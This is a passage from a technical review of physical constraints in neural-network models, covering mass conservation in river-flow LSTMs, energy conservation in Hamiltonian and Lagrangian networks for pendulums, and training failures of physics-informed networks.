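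They compared the LSTM and the MC-LSTM with two established models. The Sacramento model, a conceptual model, represents a basin as a few connected stores with simple rules for the flow between them. They fitted this model to the same years, separately for each basin. The US National Water Model simulates the land surface and river channels in more detail. Its developers had already calibrated it on data from 2009 to 2013, including any large floods in that period, which gave it a slight advantage.

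The main score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency:

NSE = 1 − Σ(predicted − observed)² / Σ(observed − mean observed)²

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average flow scores 0. The table gives medians. The training data for the ordinary test ran continuously from 1981 to 1995 and included large floods.

| Model | NSE, ordinary test | NSE, rare-flood years | Bias in highest 2% of flows, rare-flood years | Error in timing of peaks, rare-flood years (days) |
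|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.71 | 0.81 | −17% | 0.36 |
| MC-LSTM | 0.72 | 0.77 | −24% | 0.42 |
| Sacramento model | 0.63 | 0.66 | −31% | 0.72 |
| National Water Model | 0.63 | 0.67 | −20% | 0.62 |

The scores are higher in the rare-flood years because flow varies more in wet years, which increases the denominator of the NSE, so the useful comparison is between models in the same column. Mass conservation reduced accuracy most where the models had to extrapolate. The two networks were almost equal in the ordinary test, but the LSTM led by 0.04 in the rare-flood years.

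This result surprised Frame and colleagues. They had expected the constraint to help with unusually heavy rain, because an LSTM need not account for the excess water, while an MC-LSTM must store or release it. Hoedt and colleagues had also reported a smaller bias in high flows for the MC-LSTM, but this comparison varied with the test period. In a test on the 1990s, the MC-LSTM underestimated the highest flows by 17% and the LSTM by 18%. For 1996 to 2014, the MC-LSTM underestimated them by 13% and the LSTM by 7%.

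Frame and colleagues argue that a constraint can only shrink the set of functions that a network can represent, so it adds value only if it helps training find a better solution. This is true of the best possible fit to the training data, but it omits the case that matters most for extrapolation, in which several functions fit the training data equally well and the constraint excludes those that fail elsewhere, as in the addition task. For floods, the constraint evidently excluded some good functions. One possible reason is that rainfall records miss part of the rain in intense storms, and an MC-LSTM can make up the shortage only from the water it has already stored.

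Even with the constraint, the network had a higher NSE than either established model. However, the National Water Model had slightly smaller errors than the LSTM for peaks with return periods of 25 to 100 years.

### Two rainfall records that disagree

The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that measurement error might explain why deep learning predicts river flow better than conceptual models do. Conceptual models must account for all the recorded water, whereas an LSTM can learn that a particular record is usually too high or too low. Frame, Kratzert and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *On strictly enforced mass conservation constraints for modelling the Rainfall-Runoff process*, using two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS, whose long-term totals disagree. Daymet usually has more rain than NLDAS in the wetter basins of the eastern United States.

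The LSTM and the MC-LSTM were each trained on 531 US basins together, while the conceptual Sacramento model was calibrated on each basin separately. If mass conservation were the main reason conceptual models perform worse than the LSTM, the MC-LSTM, which conserves mass, should have performed about as poorly as the Sacramento model.

The table also includes the Kling–Gupta efficiency (KGE) and mutual information. KGE combines the correlation between predicted and observed flow with errors in the average and the variability, and a perfect model scores 1. Mutual information measures how much knowing the predicted flow reduces uncertainty about the observed flow, and is calculated here over all basins at once. The other two rows for each dataset are medians over 530 basins, excluding one that lacked a continuous record.

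| Rainfall data | Measure | LSTM | MC-LSTM | Sacramento model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | NSE | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Daymet | KGE | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Daymet | Mutual information | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| NLDAS | NSE | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| NLDAS | KGE | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| NLDAS | Mutual information | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.34 |

Frame and colleagues conclude that enforcing mass conservation harms skill but explains only a small fraction of the gap between deep learning and conceptual models. That fraction is small by NSE but not by mutual information. By NSE, the gap between the LSTM and the Sacramento model is 0.12 with Daymet, and imposing mass conservation on the LSTM accounts for 0.01 of it. With NLDAS it accounts for none. By mutual information, the MC-LSTM loses 0.03 of a gap of 0.07 with Daymet and 0.02 of 0.05 with NLDAS, or about 40% in both cases.

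The evidence of harm is also mixed. With Daymet, the LSTM had the higher KGE in 323 basins and the MC-LSTM in 208, but with NLDAS the MC-LSTM was higher in 282 and the LSTM in 249. The harm from conservation itself is at most the difference between the two networks, because the MC-LSTM's way of handling unobserved losses may also not suit every basin.

With Daymet rainfall, the Sacramento model predicted far too much water in the eastern basins, so Daymet probably overestimates rain there. Yet both networks were more accurate with Daymet than with NLDAS. A record can be too high on average and still be accurate about when and where rain falls, and a network trained on hundreds of basins can learn to correct the excess. The MC-LSTM can do so by sending water to its loss cell. The Sacramento model has fewer ways to adjust, and its KGE was lower with Daymet (0.59) than with NLDAS (0.68).

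The LSTM also predicted long-term totals of river flow about as well as the MC-LSTM, although the MC-LSTM was slightly better with Daymet data. The LSTM had learned an approximate water balance from the data. Frame and colleagues still recommend strict conservation for models of the whole Earth, because small unexplained losses in each basin could eventually drain the simulated water cycle, and cloud emulators need hard constraints for a similar reason.

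### Warming a basin by 4 °C

Test years from the recent past cannot show how a model will respond to a much warmer climate. Wi and Steinschneider (2024), in *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, therefore added 4 °C to every daily temperature, left precipitation unchanged, and checked whether the response was plausible. Warmer air can take up more water, so evaporation should increase and average river flow should fall.

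Wi and Steinschneider had used a simpler version of this test in 2022, which checked only whether flow changed in the right direction. An LSTM trained on 15 basins in California predicted that total flow would rise with warming in 6 of them, although it had been more accurate on historical data than three conventional models. They then added an error term to the loss so that the network also learned to predict evaporation. It learned to do this well, but its flow predictions under warming did not improve. The loss did not require the two outputs together to conserve water, so the network could predict increases in both evaporation and river flow.

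The 2024 test also examines the size of the change. It relies on potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water the atmosphere would draw from the land if the land were always wet. This atmospheric demand sets an upper limit on evaporation. Hydrologists have several formulas for it, and the study compares two.

The Hamon formula depends only on temperature T and day length. For a fixed day length,

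demand ∝ e(T) / (T + 273.2)

where e(T) is the maximum vapour pressure of air at that temperature. The Priestley–Taylor formula starts from the energy available at the surface:

demand ∝ R × s / (s + γ)

where R is net radiation, s is the slope of the curve e(T), and γ is nearly constant. Warming from 10 to 14 °C raises demand by about 28% in the first formula. In the second, with the same radiation, it raises demand by only about 10%. The two estimates then differ by about 16%, which is also the average difference across the study's basins.

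Under the historical climate the two formulas give similar values, so a model can fit past river flow equally well with either. Under warming, hydrologists consider the energy-based Priestley–Taylor estimate more realistic. A model that has learned how demand limits evaporation should predict a smaller loss of river flow with Priestley–Taylor than with Hamon, whereas one that has learned only that warm days have less flow will predict about the same loss with both.

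### Limiting evaporation by atmospheric demand

Wi and Steinschneider trained three networks and three conceptual models on 141 basins around the Great Lakes and kept 71 other basins for testing. The networks were an LSTM, an MC-LSTM and a new variant called the MC-LSTM-PET, in which the loss cell cannot remove more water than the atmosphere demands. Any excess returns to the river:

flow = water leaving the other cells + max(0, L − D)

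Here L is the water leaving the loss cell and D is that day's demand. If the loss cell releases 5 mm and the demand is 3 mm, the river receives the remaining 2 mm. The limit is also a hard constraint, although its formula resembles the one-sided penalty for an upper limit.

With the Hamon formula, all the models predicted a typical fall in average flow of 17 to 25% under warming. With the Priestley–Taylor formula, the conceptual models predicted a fall of only 6 to 9%, but the LSTM still predicted 20%. Mass conservation alone made little difference. The MC-LSTM responded similarly to both formulas and, with Priestley–Taylor, predicted a greater loss of water than the conceptual models. The MC-LSTM-PET, which also limits evaporation, predicted a much smaller loss with Priestley–Taylor than with Hamon, and its results were close to those of the conceptual models in both cases. The limit on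 evaporation therefore accounted for most of the correction.

Mass conservation was not enough because, as in the water tank, it fixes only the total. If 1,000 mm falls and 400 mm reaches the river, a 20% decline in river flow leaves a flow of 320 mm and a loss of 680 mm, while a 7% decline leaves 372 mm and 628 mm. Both pairs add up to 1,000 mm, so conservation allows either. The demand limit adds a constraint on how much water can evaporate.

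The table shows how accurately each model predicted historical flow in the 71 test basins during 2011 to 2017, after training on other basins and earlier years. The conceptual models used settings from a nearby training basin.

| Model | NSE | Error in total flow (%) | Error in low flows (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.68 | 12.2 | 27 |
| MC-LSTM | 0.65 | 12.1 | 36 |
| MC-LSTM-PET | 0.66 | 10.2 | 44 |
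| Conceptual models | 0.47 to 0.50 | 12.2 to 12.7 | 47 to 60 |

The MC-LSTM-PET had the smallest error in total flow, but its low flows were less accurate than those of the other networks. Percentage errors in low flow can be large even when the errors in millimetres are tiny, because low flows are close to zero. The LSTM had the best NSE, but its response to warming was the least plausible when the better demand formula was used.

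Wi and Steinschneider also compared the water in the loss cells with satellite-based estimates of evaporation, which none of the models had used in training. The MC-LSTM had a median KGE of 0.53 to 0.57, and on some days its loss cell removed two to five times the estimated evaporation. The MC-LSTM-PET performed about as well as the two best conceptual models, which scored 0.79 to 0.80. The satellite product and the models in this comparison all use the Priestley–Taylor formula, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

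Some responses remained implausible even with the limit. The networks also receive long-term averages for each basin, such as its mean temperature and the share of precipitation that falls as snow. When Wi and Steinschneider changed these averages to match the warmer climate, all three networks predicted increases in flow at 15 to 40% of the basins, depending on the network and the demand formula. The networks also shifted the high-flow season less than the conceptual models did, by about a week in the median. Earlier snowmelt, which a limit on evaporation does not describe, causes much of that shift.

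The limit can be misspecified because it assumes that all the missing water evaporates. That is reasonable for the fairly large, flat and humid basins around the Great Lakes. But where a city or canal removes water, the true loss can exceed atmospheric demand, and the MC-LSTM-PET would wrongly return the excess to the river. Hybrid models that build in more of a conceptual model's equations carry a similar risk. Wi and Steinschneider cite evidence that some of these hybrids match LSTMs in accuracy but do worse in cold or dry regions and in basins that people have heavily altered.

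### Training on more varied basins

Training on warmer basins might teach a network what happens when a cool basin warms, without any added physics. Wi and Steinschneider's 2022 test also included an LSTM trained on 531 basins across the United States. It predicted that flow would rise with warming in 27 of them, about 5%, compared with 6 of 15 basins for the California network. Some of the 27 contain glaciers, where extra melting can increase flow for a time, so some of these predictions may have been right.

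Training on more varied data improved the direction of the predicted response more than its size. For 29 basins around the Great Lakes, the national network predicted a median fall in flow of about 25% under 4 °C of warming, 16 to 19 percentage points more than the conceptual models that used Priestley–Taylor demand. But the national network represented the seasonal shift better than the regional networks did, and its predictions remained stable when the long-term averages changed.

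Wi and Steinschneider traced the excessive loss to a correlation between temperature and sunlight in the training data. They compared pairs of basins with almost equal precipitation. Where one basin was 4 °C warmer than the other, its river flow was about 20% lower, its atmospheric demand was about 20% higher, and it received about 9% more sunlight. Warming a basin by 4 °C without adding sunlight raises demand by only 9 to 14%. The network had probably learned the combined effect of heat and sunlight as an effect of temperature alone. Training on more basins with the same correlation would not separate the two effects. Cloud and climate models trained on linked changes in carbon dioxide and sea temperature similarly could not separate the effects of those two variables.

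Training on a wider range of basins does not always help. In *Metamorphic Testing of Machine Learning and Conceptual Hydrologic Models*, Reichert and colleagues (2023) made similar changes to temperature and precipitation. Their LSTM responded unexpectedly to warming in low-lying basins, and training it on those basins alone improved the response. They also found that models with different structures could all respond in the expected direction but differ in the size of the response.

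### Objections to the warming test

Daniel Klotz, who helped develop the MC-LSTM, reviewed the preprint of the warming study, *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall-runoff projections* (2023). He supported publication but objected to how the preprint presented the LSTM's failure. Adding 4 °C to every day while leaving sunlight, wind and precipitation unchanged creates weather that no basin has ever had. Statistical learning assumes that new data resemble the training data, so in Klotz's view nobody should expect an ordinary LSTM to pass such a test. He asked the authors to explain this in the introduction and cite research on distribution shift and causality. He was also impressed that a network with only a few more built-in assumptions already gave promising results.

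In *Response to Reviewers*, Wi and Steinschneider accepted much of the technical point but put the new material in the discussion, because they thought it would make the introduction too dense for students. Klotz replied that this was not what he had asked for, though he recommended acceptance. He also argued that the national network's better results contradicted the claim that physical constraints were necessary. Wi and Steinschneider adopted his proposed wording, that modellers need either large datasets with conditions like those of the future climate or theory to guide the choice of model. They also changed "is not able to" to "did not" in a statement that a standard LSTM could not predict plausible responses.

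They also disagreed about the remark that the LSTM failed despite its excellent historical accuracy. Klotz wanted to delete it because accuracy under familiar conditions is weak evidence of how a model performs when conditions shift. The authors kept it because they knew many hydrologists who did not find this obvious.

Klotz's objection limits what the test can show about real climate change, in which humidity, sunlight and rainfall change along with temperature. An LSTM might do better if its inputs changed together realistically, and Wi and Steinschneider suggest testing this with the output of climate models. The objection applies less to the comparison between the three networks, because they all received the same artificial weather. When the usual link between temperature and evaporative demand had changed, the limit on evaporation kept the average response plausible, but conservation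 of mass alone did not.

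## Pendulums: whether energy conservation improves long predictions

A simulated pendulum without friction is a cleaner test than a river basin of whether a conservation law improves long-term predictions. The pendulum's energy stays exactly constant, whereas a river basin gains and loses water by routes that nobody measures.

Two numbers describe the pendulum at any moment: its angle q from the vertical, in radians, and its momentum p. If mass, length and gravity all equal 1, the motion follows

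dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −sin q

and the energy is

H = ½p² + (1 − cos q)

The first term is the kinetic energy and the second is the potential energy. A pendulum released at 60° starts with H = 0.5. At the bottom of the swing, all of this energy is kinetic, so p is 1 or −1.

Small errors build up when a model predicts this motion step by step. For small swings, sin q is close to q, and the simplest way to take a step of length h is to move from (q, p) to (q + hp, p − hq). This multiplies the energy by 1 + h². A step of 0.1 adds only 1%, but a full back-and-forth swing takes 63 steps, which together add 87%. In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) found that an ordinary network trained on a frictionless spring drifted in a similar way, gradually moving to higher or lower energies.

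### A penalty on the energy of a predicted path

Suppose a model starts from the state z₀ and predicts the states z₁, …, z_N. An energy penalty is the mean squared departure from the starting energy:

P = (1/N) Σ (H(zₙ) − H(z₀))²

*Aspects of N=2 SUSY gauge theories and applications to Quantum Field Theory* (2026) combines a penalty of this kind with an equation penalty and reports faster and more stable training. It also warns against comparing total losses at different penalty weights, because the weight itself changes the size of the loss.

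The penalty allows some physically impossible predictions. Suppose a pendulum passes through the bottom with p = 1, and a model predicts that it stays at q = 0 and p = 1 forever. The energy is 0.5 at every step, so the penalty is zero, although a pendulum with momentum cannot stand still. A path that runs through the correct states at half the correct speed, or backwards, also has a penalty of zero. Constant energy confines the state to a curve in the plane of q and p, but does not determine when the state reaches each point on it. The state of two linked pendulums takes four numbers to describe, but there is still only one total energy, so the penalty constrains even less of their motion.

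The equation of motion rules out the frozen pendulum, but only at the times where training enforces it. In *Physics-Conforming Latent Twins*, Chung, Bu and Verma (2026) trained a physics-informed network on 20 measurements from times 0 to 2, with a penalty for violating the equation at 500 collocation points between times 0 and 10, and an energy penalty. Up to time 10, the network was more accurate than one trained without the energy penalty. Between times 10 and 15, which training had not covered, it became less accurate.

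Another of their networks stayed accurate up to time 15. It translates the state into an internal code and moves that code forward in time in a way that keeps a built-in energy constant. It had trained on about 26,000 pairs of states, so comparing it with the physics-informed network does not isolate the effect of the hard constraint. A better comparison is the same design without the constraint, which drifted after time 10. The test used a single trajectory that repeats about every 2.1 time units, so the later period contained no states new to the models.

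A heavier penalty can delay energy drift without preventing it. In *Conservation Buys Stability and Factoring Buys Counterfactuals in Physical World Models* (2026), a network with an energy penalty of weight 1 produced infinite or undefined values in 123 of 192 test runs, while a weight of 100 produced none. At the higher weight, the energy still drifted by about 1% at the shortest of three horizons, 33% at the next, and more than 100 times its original value at the longest. Only a model with energy-conserving structure built in kept the drift bounded.

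That stability did not help the model when the law changed. A pendulum moved from the Earth to the Moon still conserves energy, but the formula for its energy changes, so a model that conserves the old quantity predicts the wrong motion.

### When the pendulum should lose energy

Friction adds a term to the equation for momentum:

dp/dt = −sin q − cp

where c measures its strength. The energy then changes at the rate

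dH/dt = p(−sin q − cp) + p sin q = −cp²

so it falls whenever the pendulum moves. A penalty for any change in energy is now misspecified. The correct path has a positive penalty, while the frozen pendulum still has a penalty of zero.

Chung and colleagues give a one-sided alternative for systems that lose energy, which penalises only increases:

P = average of max(0, H(later) − H(earlier))²

This rule holds for any amount of friction, but it also permits any rate of energy loss. Penalising departures from dH/dt = −cp² is stricter, but requires knowing the value of c, which may change with the surroundings.

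### Energy weights in a Lagrangian network

Lagrangian networks learn a system's kinetic and potential energy and calculate its acceleration from the difference between them, using a general form of Newton's laws. *History-informed Lagrangian Neural Networks* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) adapts this design to cases where only positions are available. Its network infers velocity from the last eight positions, then predicts 32 steps of 0.05 time units each.

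Their energy term is the mean squared difference between the energies of the predicted and true states at the same moment. The term remains correct when friction reduces the pendulum's energy, because the target is the true energy at each moment. However, calculating the term requires the true path, so it cannot constrain predictions at unlabelled inputs. The table gives mean squared errors for a frictionless pendulum at four penalty weights.

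| Penalty weight | Average error | Error at step 32 | Energy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.118 | 0.261 | 3.147 |
| 0.001 | 0.116 | 0.253 | 2.680 |
| 0.01 | 0.103 | 0.271 | 1.705 |
| 0.05 | 0.261 | 0.495 | 4.041 |

Giving the energy term a weight of 0.01 reduced the energy error by 46% and the average error by 13%, although the error at the last step rose slightly. At a weight of 0.05, every error was higher than with no energy term. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as over-regularisation.

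Poor training is a more likely explanation than a conflict between the law and the data. The energy targets come from the same true path as the other labels, so a perfect model would match both. Moreover, a larger weight should not increase the energy error on the training data if training finds the best solution. Let f minimise E + λP, and let g minimise E + μP with a larger weight μ. Then

E(f) + λP(f) ≤ E(g) + λP(g)

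E(g) + μP(g) ≤ E(f) + μP(f)

Adding these inequalities and cancelling gives (μ − λ)P(g) ≤ (μ − λ)P(f), so P(g) cannot exceed P(f). The measured energy error more than doubled between weights of 0.01 and 0.05. These are test errors, and Zhang and colleagues do not report the spread between repeated runs, so chance may also have contributed.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the way the network stepped through time mattered more than the energy term. The average error was 0.449 with the simplest stepping method and training that did not trace errors back through earlier steps. A more accurate method with full tracing reduced it to 0.118 without any energy term.

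They also tested a damped pendulum, which lost an average of about 1.24 units of energy over the 32 steps. Their network, which can learn a friction term, had an energy error of 0.107, compared with 0.987 for a standard Lagrangian network. Part of this advantage may come from inferring the velocity.

### Hamiltonian networks

A Hamiltonian network has a single output, Ĥ(q, p), which plays the role of the energy. Software calculates the motion from its derivatives:

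dq/dt = ∂Ĥ/∂p and dp/dt = −∂Ĥ/∂q

Along the resulting path,

dĤ/dt = (∂Ĥ/∂q)(∂Ĥ/∂p) − (∂Ĥ/∂p)(∂Ĥ/∂q) = 0

so Ĥ stays constant whatever the network's parameters are, apart from errors in the time steps. This is a hard constraint on the learned energy, which may differ from the true energy H.

In the original experiments, Greydanus and colleagues found that Hamiltonian and ordinary networks fitted the rates of change in simple systems about equally well, but the Hamiltonian ones conserved energy much better. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation for Symplectic Learning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a simulated pendulum. The test errors were 0.0385 for the Hamiltonian network and 0.0380 for the ordinary one, while the energy errors were 0.0288 and 0.0412, respectively.

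Greydanus and colleagues also used measurements from a real pendulum with a little friction. The pendulum was losing energy, but the Hamiltonian network roughly conserved it, which they call a fundamental limitation of the method.

### Separating energy conservation from other structure

Hamilton's equations also specify how the state moves along its energy curve, so a Hamiltonian network's advantage may not come from conserving energy. In *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) tested the parts of the structure separately. They mainly compared Hamiltonian networks with neural ODEs, which predict the rates of change directly and use a numerical solver to add them up. The tests used simulated chains of pendulums and pendulums joined by springs, with predictions 20 times as long as the training sequences.

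Hamiltonian networks predicted the motion better than plain neural ODEs. But when Gruver and colleagues plotted energy error against prediction error, both kinds of model fell along the same line, so a Hamiltonian network conserved the true energy no better than a neural ODE with the same prediction error. The energy errors of both grew roughly in proportion to time.

They then added a penalty for departures from Hamiltonian structure to the neural ODE. For a single pendulum with predicted rates dq/dt = f and dp/dt = g, the residual is

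∂f/∂q + ∂g/∂p

The residual is zero everywhere exactly when some function Ĥ produces f and g through Hamilton's equations, so the penalty does not require a formula for the energy. With friction, the true residual is −c rather than zero, so the penalty is misspecified. On the frictionless systems, even the best penalty weight barely improved long predictions. In some cases, networks with residuals closer to zero predicted the motion less accurately.

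Most of the benefit came from a simpler rule, that velocity is the rate of change of position:

dq/dt = v and dv/dt = A(q, v)

The network learns only the acceleration, and the rate of change of position is set equal to the velocity. Gruver and colleagues call this second-order structure. It rules out the frozen pendulum, because the position must change whenever the velocity is not zero. The structure also holds when there is friction. Neural ODEs with this structure performed nearly as well as Hamiltonian networks on many of the systems.

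A gap remained for chains of pendulums described by angles. The equations for their acceleration have many more terms than the formula for their energy, so the energy is easier to learn. For spring pendulums described by x and y coordinates, the acceleration and energy formulas are about equally complicated, and the neural ODE did as well or slightly better.

With friction, second-order neural ODEs nearly matched a Hamiltonian design that had an added friction term, with far fewer parameters. Gruver and colleagues also tried simulated robots, whose motors add energy and whose contacts with the ground remove it. They trained the models on sequences of three steps and tested them on sequences of 200. Second-order neural ODEs did best, and Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every robot.

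Botev, Jaegle and colleagues (2021), in *Which priors matter?*, had reached a compatible result with models that learn from images. Each model trained on 60-step predictions, and the test measured how much of a far longer sequence it could predict before its images clearly diverged from the true ones. On the plain pendulum, Hamiltonian and Lagrangian models lasted 11 to 15% of the sequence. A neural ODE lasted 26%, and one trained to predict both forwards and backwards in time lasted 45%, though results varied widely between sequences. Training in both directions also imposes a physical constraint, since the equations of a frictionless pendulum work both forwards and backwards in time.

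### Later tests of the 2022 result

Some later evidence is more favourable to energy-related structure than Gruver and colleagues were. *Lagrangian neural ODEs* (Wolf, Buck and Schäfer, 2025) started from a neural ODE that already had second-order structure and added a penalty that is zero when the predicted acceleration could come from some Lagrangian. In simple systems, the Lagrangian is kinetic energy minus potential energy.

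They trained 40 networks with the penalty and 40 without on an undamped oscillator, which moves like a pendulum with small swings. The penalty significantly reduced the error, including on predictions up to twice as long as the training period. The training data covered one oscillation from a narrow range of starting points, with only seven measurement times. With so little data, the penalty may have had more error to correct than in the 2022 experiments.

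With strong damping, the same penalty made the fit clearly worse when it required a Lagrangian that stays fixed over time, because the damped oscillator has no such Lagrangian. When Wolf and colleagues let the Lagrangian change with time, the network fitted the data as well as one without the penalty. The damped oscillator does have a Lagrangian of this kind, but requiring one no longer implies that energy is constant.

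*A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe, 2026) compared a Hamiltonian network with an ordinary one of almost the same size. Both learned from the same 70 pendulum trajectories, each 10 time units long, and used the same stepping method. The table gives averages over five training runs. Prediction errors are mean squared errors in millionths, and energy drift is the largest departure from the starting energy, in ten-thousandths.

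| Length of prediction | Prediction error, ordinary | Prediction error, Hamiltonian | Energy drift, ordinary | Energy drift, Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.80 | 2.29 | 9.85 | 2.16 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 8.93 | 18.8 | 2.16 |
| 50 | 251 | 55.3 | 45.5 | 2.16 |
| 100 | 3,490 | 221 | 90.8 | 2.16 |

At time 100, the Hamiltonian network's energy drift was 42 times smaller than the ordinary network's, and its prediction error was about 16 times smaller. The second ratio is imprecise because the ordinary network's error varied greatly between training runs.

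The drift in the last column stays constant, unlike the steadily growing drift that Gruver and colleagues observed. They argued that Ĥ can have nearly the right derivatives and still differ greatly from the true energy, because small errors in the derivatives add up across the range of states. In a limited range, however, their total effect is bounded. Suppose the derivatives of Ĥ are within δ of the true ones throughout a square whose corners are at most D apart. The gap between Ĥ and H can then vary by at most δD inside the square. Since Ĥ stays constant along a predicted path, the true energy can drift by at most δD, however long the prediction runs.

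In the 2026 experiment, δ averaged about 0.0003 and D was 2.8, which gives a rough limit of 0.0008. The measured drift was 0.0002. The pendulum chains have many more possible states, so the 2022 predictions may have reached states where the networks were less accurate, or may have ended before the drift levelled off.

The Hamiltonian network's prediction error grew almost 100-fold between times 10 and 100, while its energy drift did not change. A timing error can cause this, since a pendulum that swings slightly too fast conserves energy but gradually gets ahead of the true one.

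The Hamiltonian network's advantage also depended on the amount of data. With eight training trajectories, its error in the predicted rates of change was twice the ordinary network's, but with 16 or more its error was lower. Kemunto and colleagues did not test a network with second-order structure. Their ordinary network had to learn from data that momentum determines how fast the angle changes, so part of the Hamiltonian network's lead may come from the simpler rule that Gruver and colleagues identified.

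## Convection, quantum waves and fluid mixing: when a penalty harms the model

In one of the pendulum experiments, increasing the weight of an energy term made every error larger, even though the law was true and the labels obeyed it. A penalty can harm a model in several ways, which need different remedies. Training may fail to find the function that minimises the loss. The data supplied with the law may be wrong, and a correct equation then spreads their errors through the rest of the solution. The weight may also be so large that training reduces the residual but makes the model less accurate.

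### A travelling wave that networks failed to learn

Convection is transport by a flow, as when a steady wind carries smoke. In one dimension, with speed β, the transported quantity u follows

∂u/∂t + β ∂u/∂x = 0

Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, tested small networks on this equation. The wave starts as sin x on a ring of length 2π, so the exact solution is sin(x − βt), the same wave moved a distance βt. Training penalised departures from the initial wave, mismatch where the ends of the ring meet, and the equation's residual at random collocation points. The networks received no measurements from after the start.

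The networks learned slow waves well, but above β = 10 their relative error approached 100%. They matched the start of the motion but failed to reproduce the wave after a certain time. Krishnapriyan and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 2 and averaged over at least ten random starts, so an unlucky setting is unlikely to explain the errors.

They then plotted how the loss changed as they moved a trained network's parameters along the two directions in which the loss curves most sharply. The surface was smooth at β = 1 but irregular and lopsided at higher speeds, where training had stopped at a high loss. At β = 30, increasing the penalty weight made the surface more complex and lowered the error slightly, but the error stayed high at every weight they tried.

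Part of the difficulty is that the penalty is much more sensitive to some errors than to others. Suppose a network's output differs from the exact solution by a small ripple. A ripple that moves with the flow, ε sin(x − βt), has a residual of zero, so only the initial condition can correct it. A stationary ripple, ε sin x, has a residual of βε cos x, with a mean square of β²ε²/2. Raising β from 1 to 30 therefore multiplies the penalty for the stationary ripple by 900, while the penalty for the moving ripple stays at zero.

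A loss is ill-conditioned when it is much steeper in some directions than in others. One example is the loss ½(a² + 900b²). Gradient descent moves each parameter against its slope, so a step of size η multiplies a by 1 − η and b by 1 − 900η. If η is larger than 2/900, b grows without limit, but at smaller step sizes a takes more than a thousand steps to shrink tenfold.

Krishnapriyan and colleagues estimate that the penalty's sensitivity to small changes in the output grows as (βN)² for convection on a grid of N points, and as (νN²)² for diffusion with coefficient ν. Higher derivatives increase this sensitivity. For example, a ripple of height 0.01 and frequency 10 has a second derivative of up to 1 and a fourth derivative of up to 100. According to *Investigating and Mitigating Failure Modes in Physics-informed Neural Networks (PINNs)* (2022), high-order equations amplify noise in a network's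 predictions this way, especially early in training, which contaminates the gradients.

### Starting with an easier problem

Krishnapriyan and colleagues found two ways to make the same networks succeed. In curriculum training, they trained a network at a low speed, then used its parameters to start training at a higher speed, and repeated this until they reached the target speed. In time-stepping, they trained on one short segment of time and used the prediction at its end as the initial condition for the next segment, without increasing the total number of collocation points.

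The table gives relative errors. The reaction equation describes a quantity that grows towards a limit at rate ρ. In the reaction–diffusion equation, the quantity also spreads.

| Problem | Remedy | Ordinary training | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, β = 20 | Curriculum | 0.750 | 0.0098 |
| Convection, β = 30 | Curriculum | 0.897 | 0.020 |
| Convection, β = 40 | Curriculum | 0.961 | 0.053 |
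| Convection, β = 30 | Segments of 0.1 | 0.738 | 0.105 |
| Reaction, ρ = 10 | Segments of 0.1 | 0.996 | 0.075 |
| Reaction–diffusion, ν = 5, ρ = 5 | Segments of 0.1 | 0.935 | 0.024 |

At β = 30, curriculum training reduced the error 44-fold and time-stepping reduced it sevenfold. The two tests used different numbers of collocation points, which may be why their errors under ordinary training differ.

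Neither remedy changes the architecture, so the networks could already represent a good solution. The law was also correct, and the exact solution makes every term of the loss zero. The original failures therefore came from training, not over-regularisation.

### Local minima or early stopping

Krishnapriyan and colleagues concluded that training had got stuck in a local minimum, a low point with higher loss all around it. Xu, Liu and colleagues dispute this in *FP64 is All You Need* (2025). Both groups used L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the loss from its recent steps. Xu and colleagues found that ordinary networks failed on the convection equation with 32-bit numbers, the usual default, but succeeded with 64-bit numbers and all other settings the same. They report that switching to 64-bit numbers also worked for reaction, wave and Allen–Cahn problems.

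A 32-bit number holds about seven significant digits and a 64-bit number about sixteen, so adding 0.00000001 to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic gives exactly 1. Where the loss surface is nearly flat, the improvement from each step can become too small for 32-bit arithmetic to represent, and L-BFGS then stops as if it had converged.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from a restart. Xu and colleagues took a network that had stopped at a wrong solution of the convection equation, switched it to 64-bit numbers and trained it for 2,000 more iterations. The loss fell slightly, without the rise they would expect if a barrier stood in the way, and the error in the solution dropped steeply. They also point out that 2,000 random starts all failed, but this is weaker evidence because one very wide local minimum could trap them all.

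A small loss did not reliably indicate an accurate solution in these tests. On the convection equation, the ordinary networks in the comparison had an average loss of 0.013 but a relative error of 69%. Xu and colleagues describe a stage of training in which the loss is near zero but the solution is still wrong. Faster convection prolongs this stage and therefore requires more precise arithmetic.

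### Conflicting gradients

Higher numerical precision does not help when a training step that reduces one term of the loss increases another. A term's gradient is the list of its slopes with respect to the network's parameters. *Per-Loss Adapters for Gradient Conflict in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) defines a conflict between two terms as a negative cosine between their gradients, meaning the gradients point more than 90° apart.

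Suppose that a network has two parameters, and that the gradient of the data error is (1, 0) and the gradient of the penalty is (−1, 2). The cosine of the angle between them is −0.45, so a small gradient-descent step on the data error alone raises the penalty. Changing the penalty weight changes the length of the penalty's gradient but not its direction, so the conflict remains at every weight. A loss with five terms has ten pairs of terms that can conflict.

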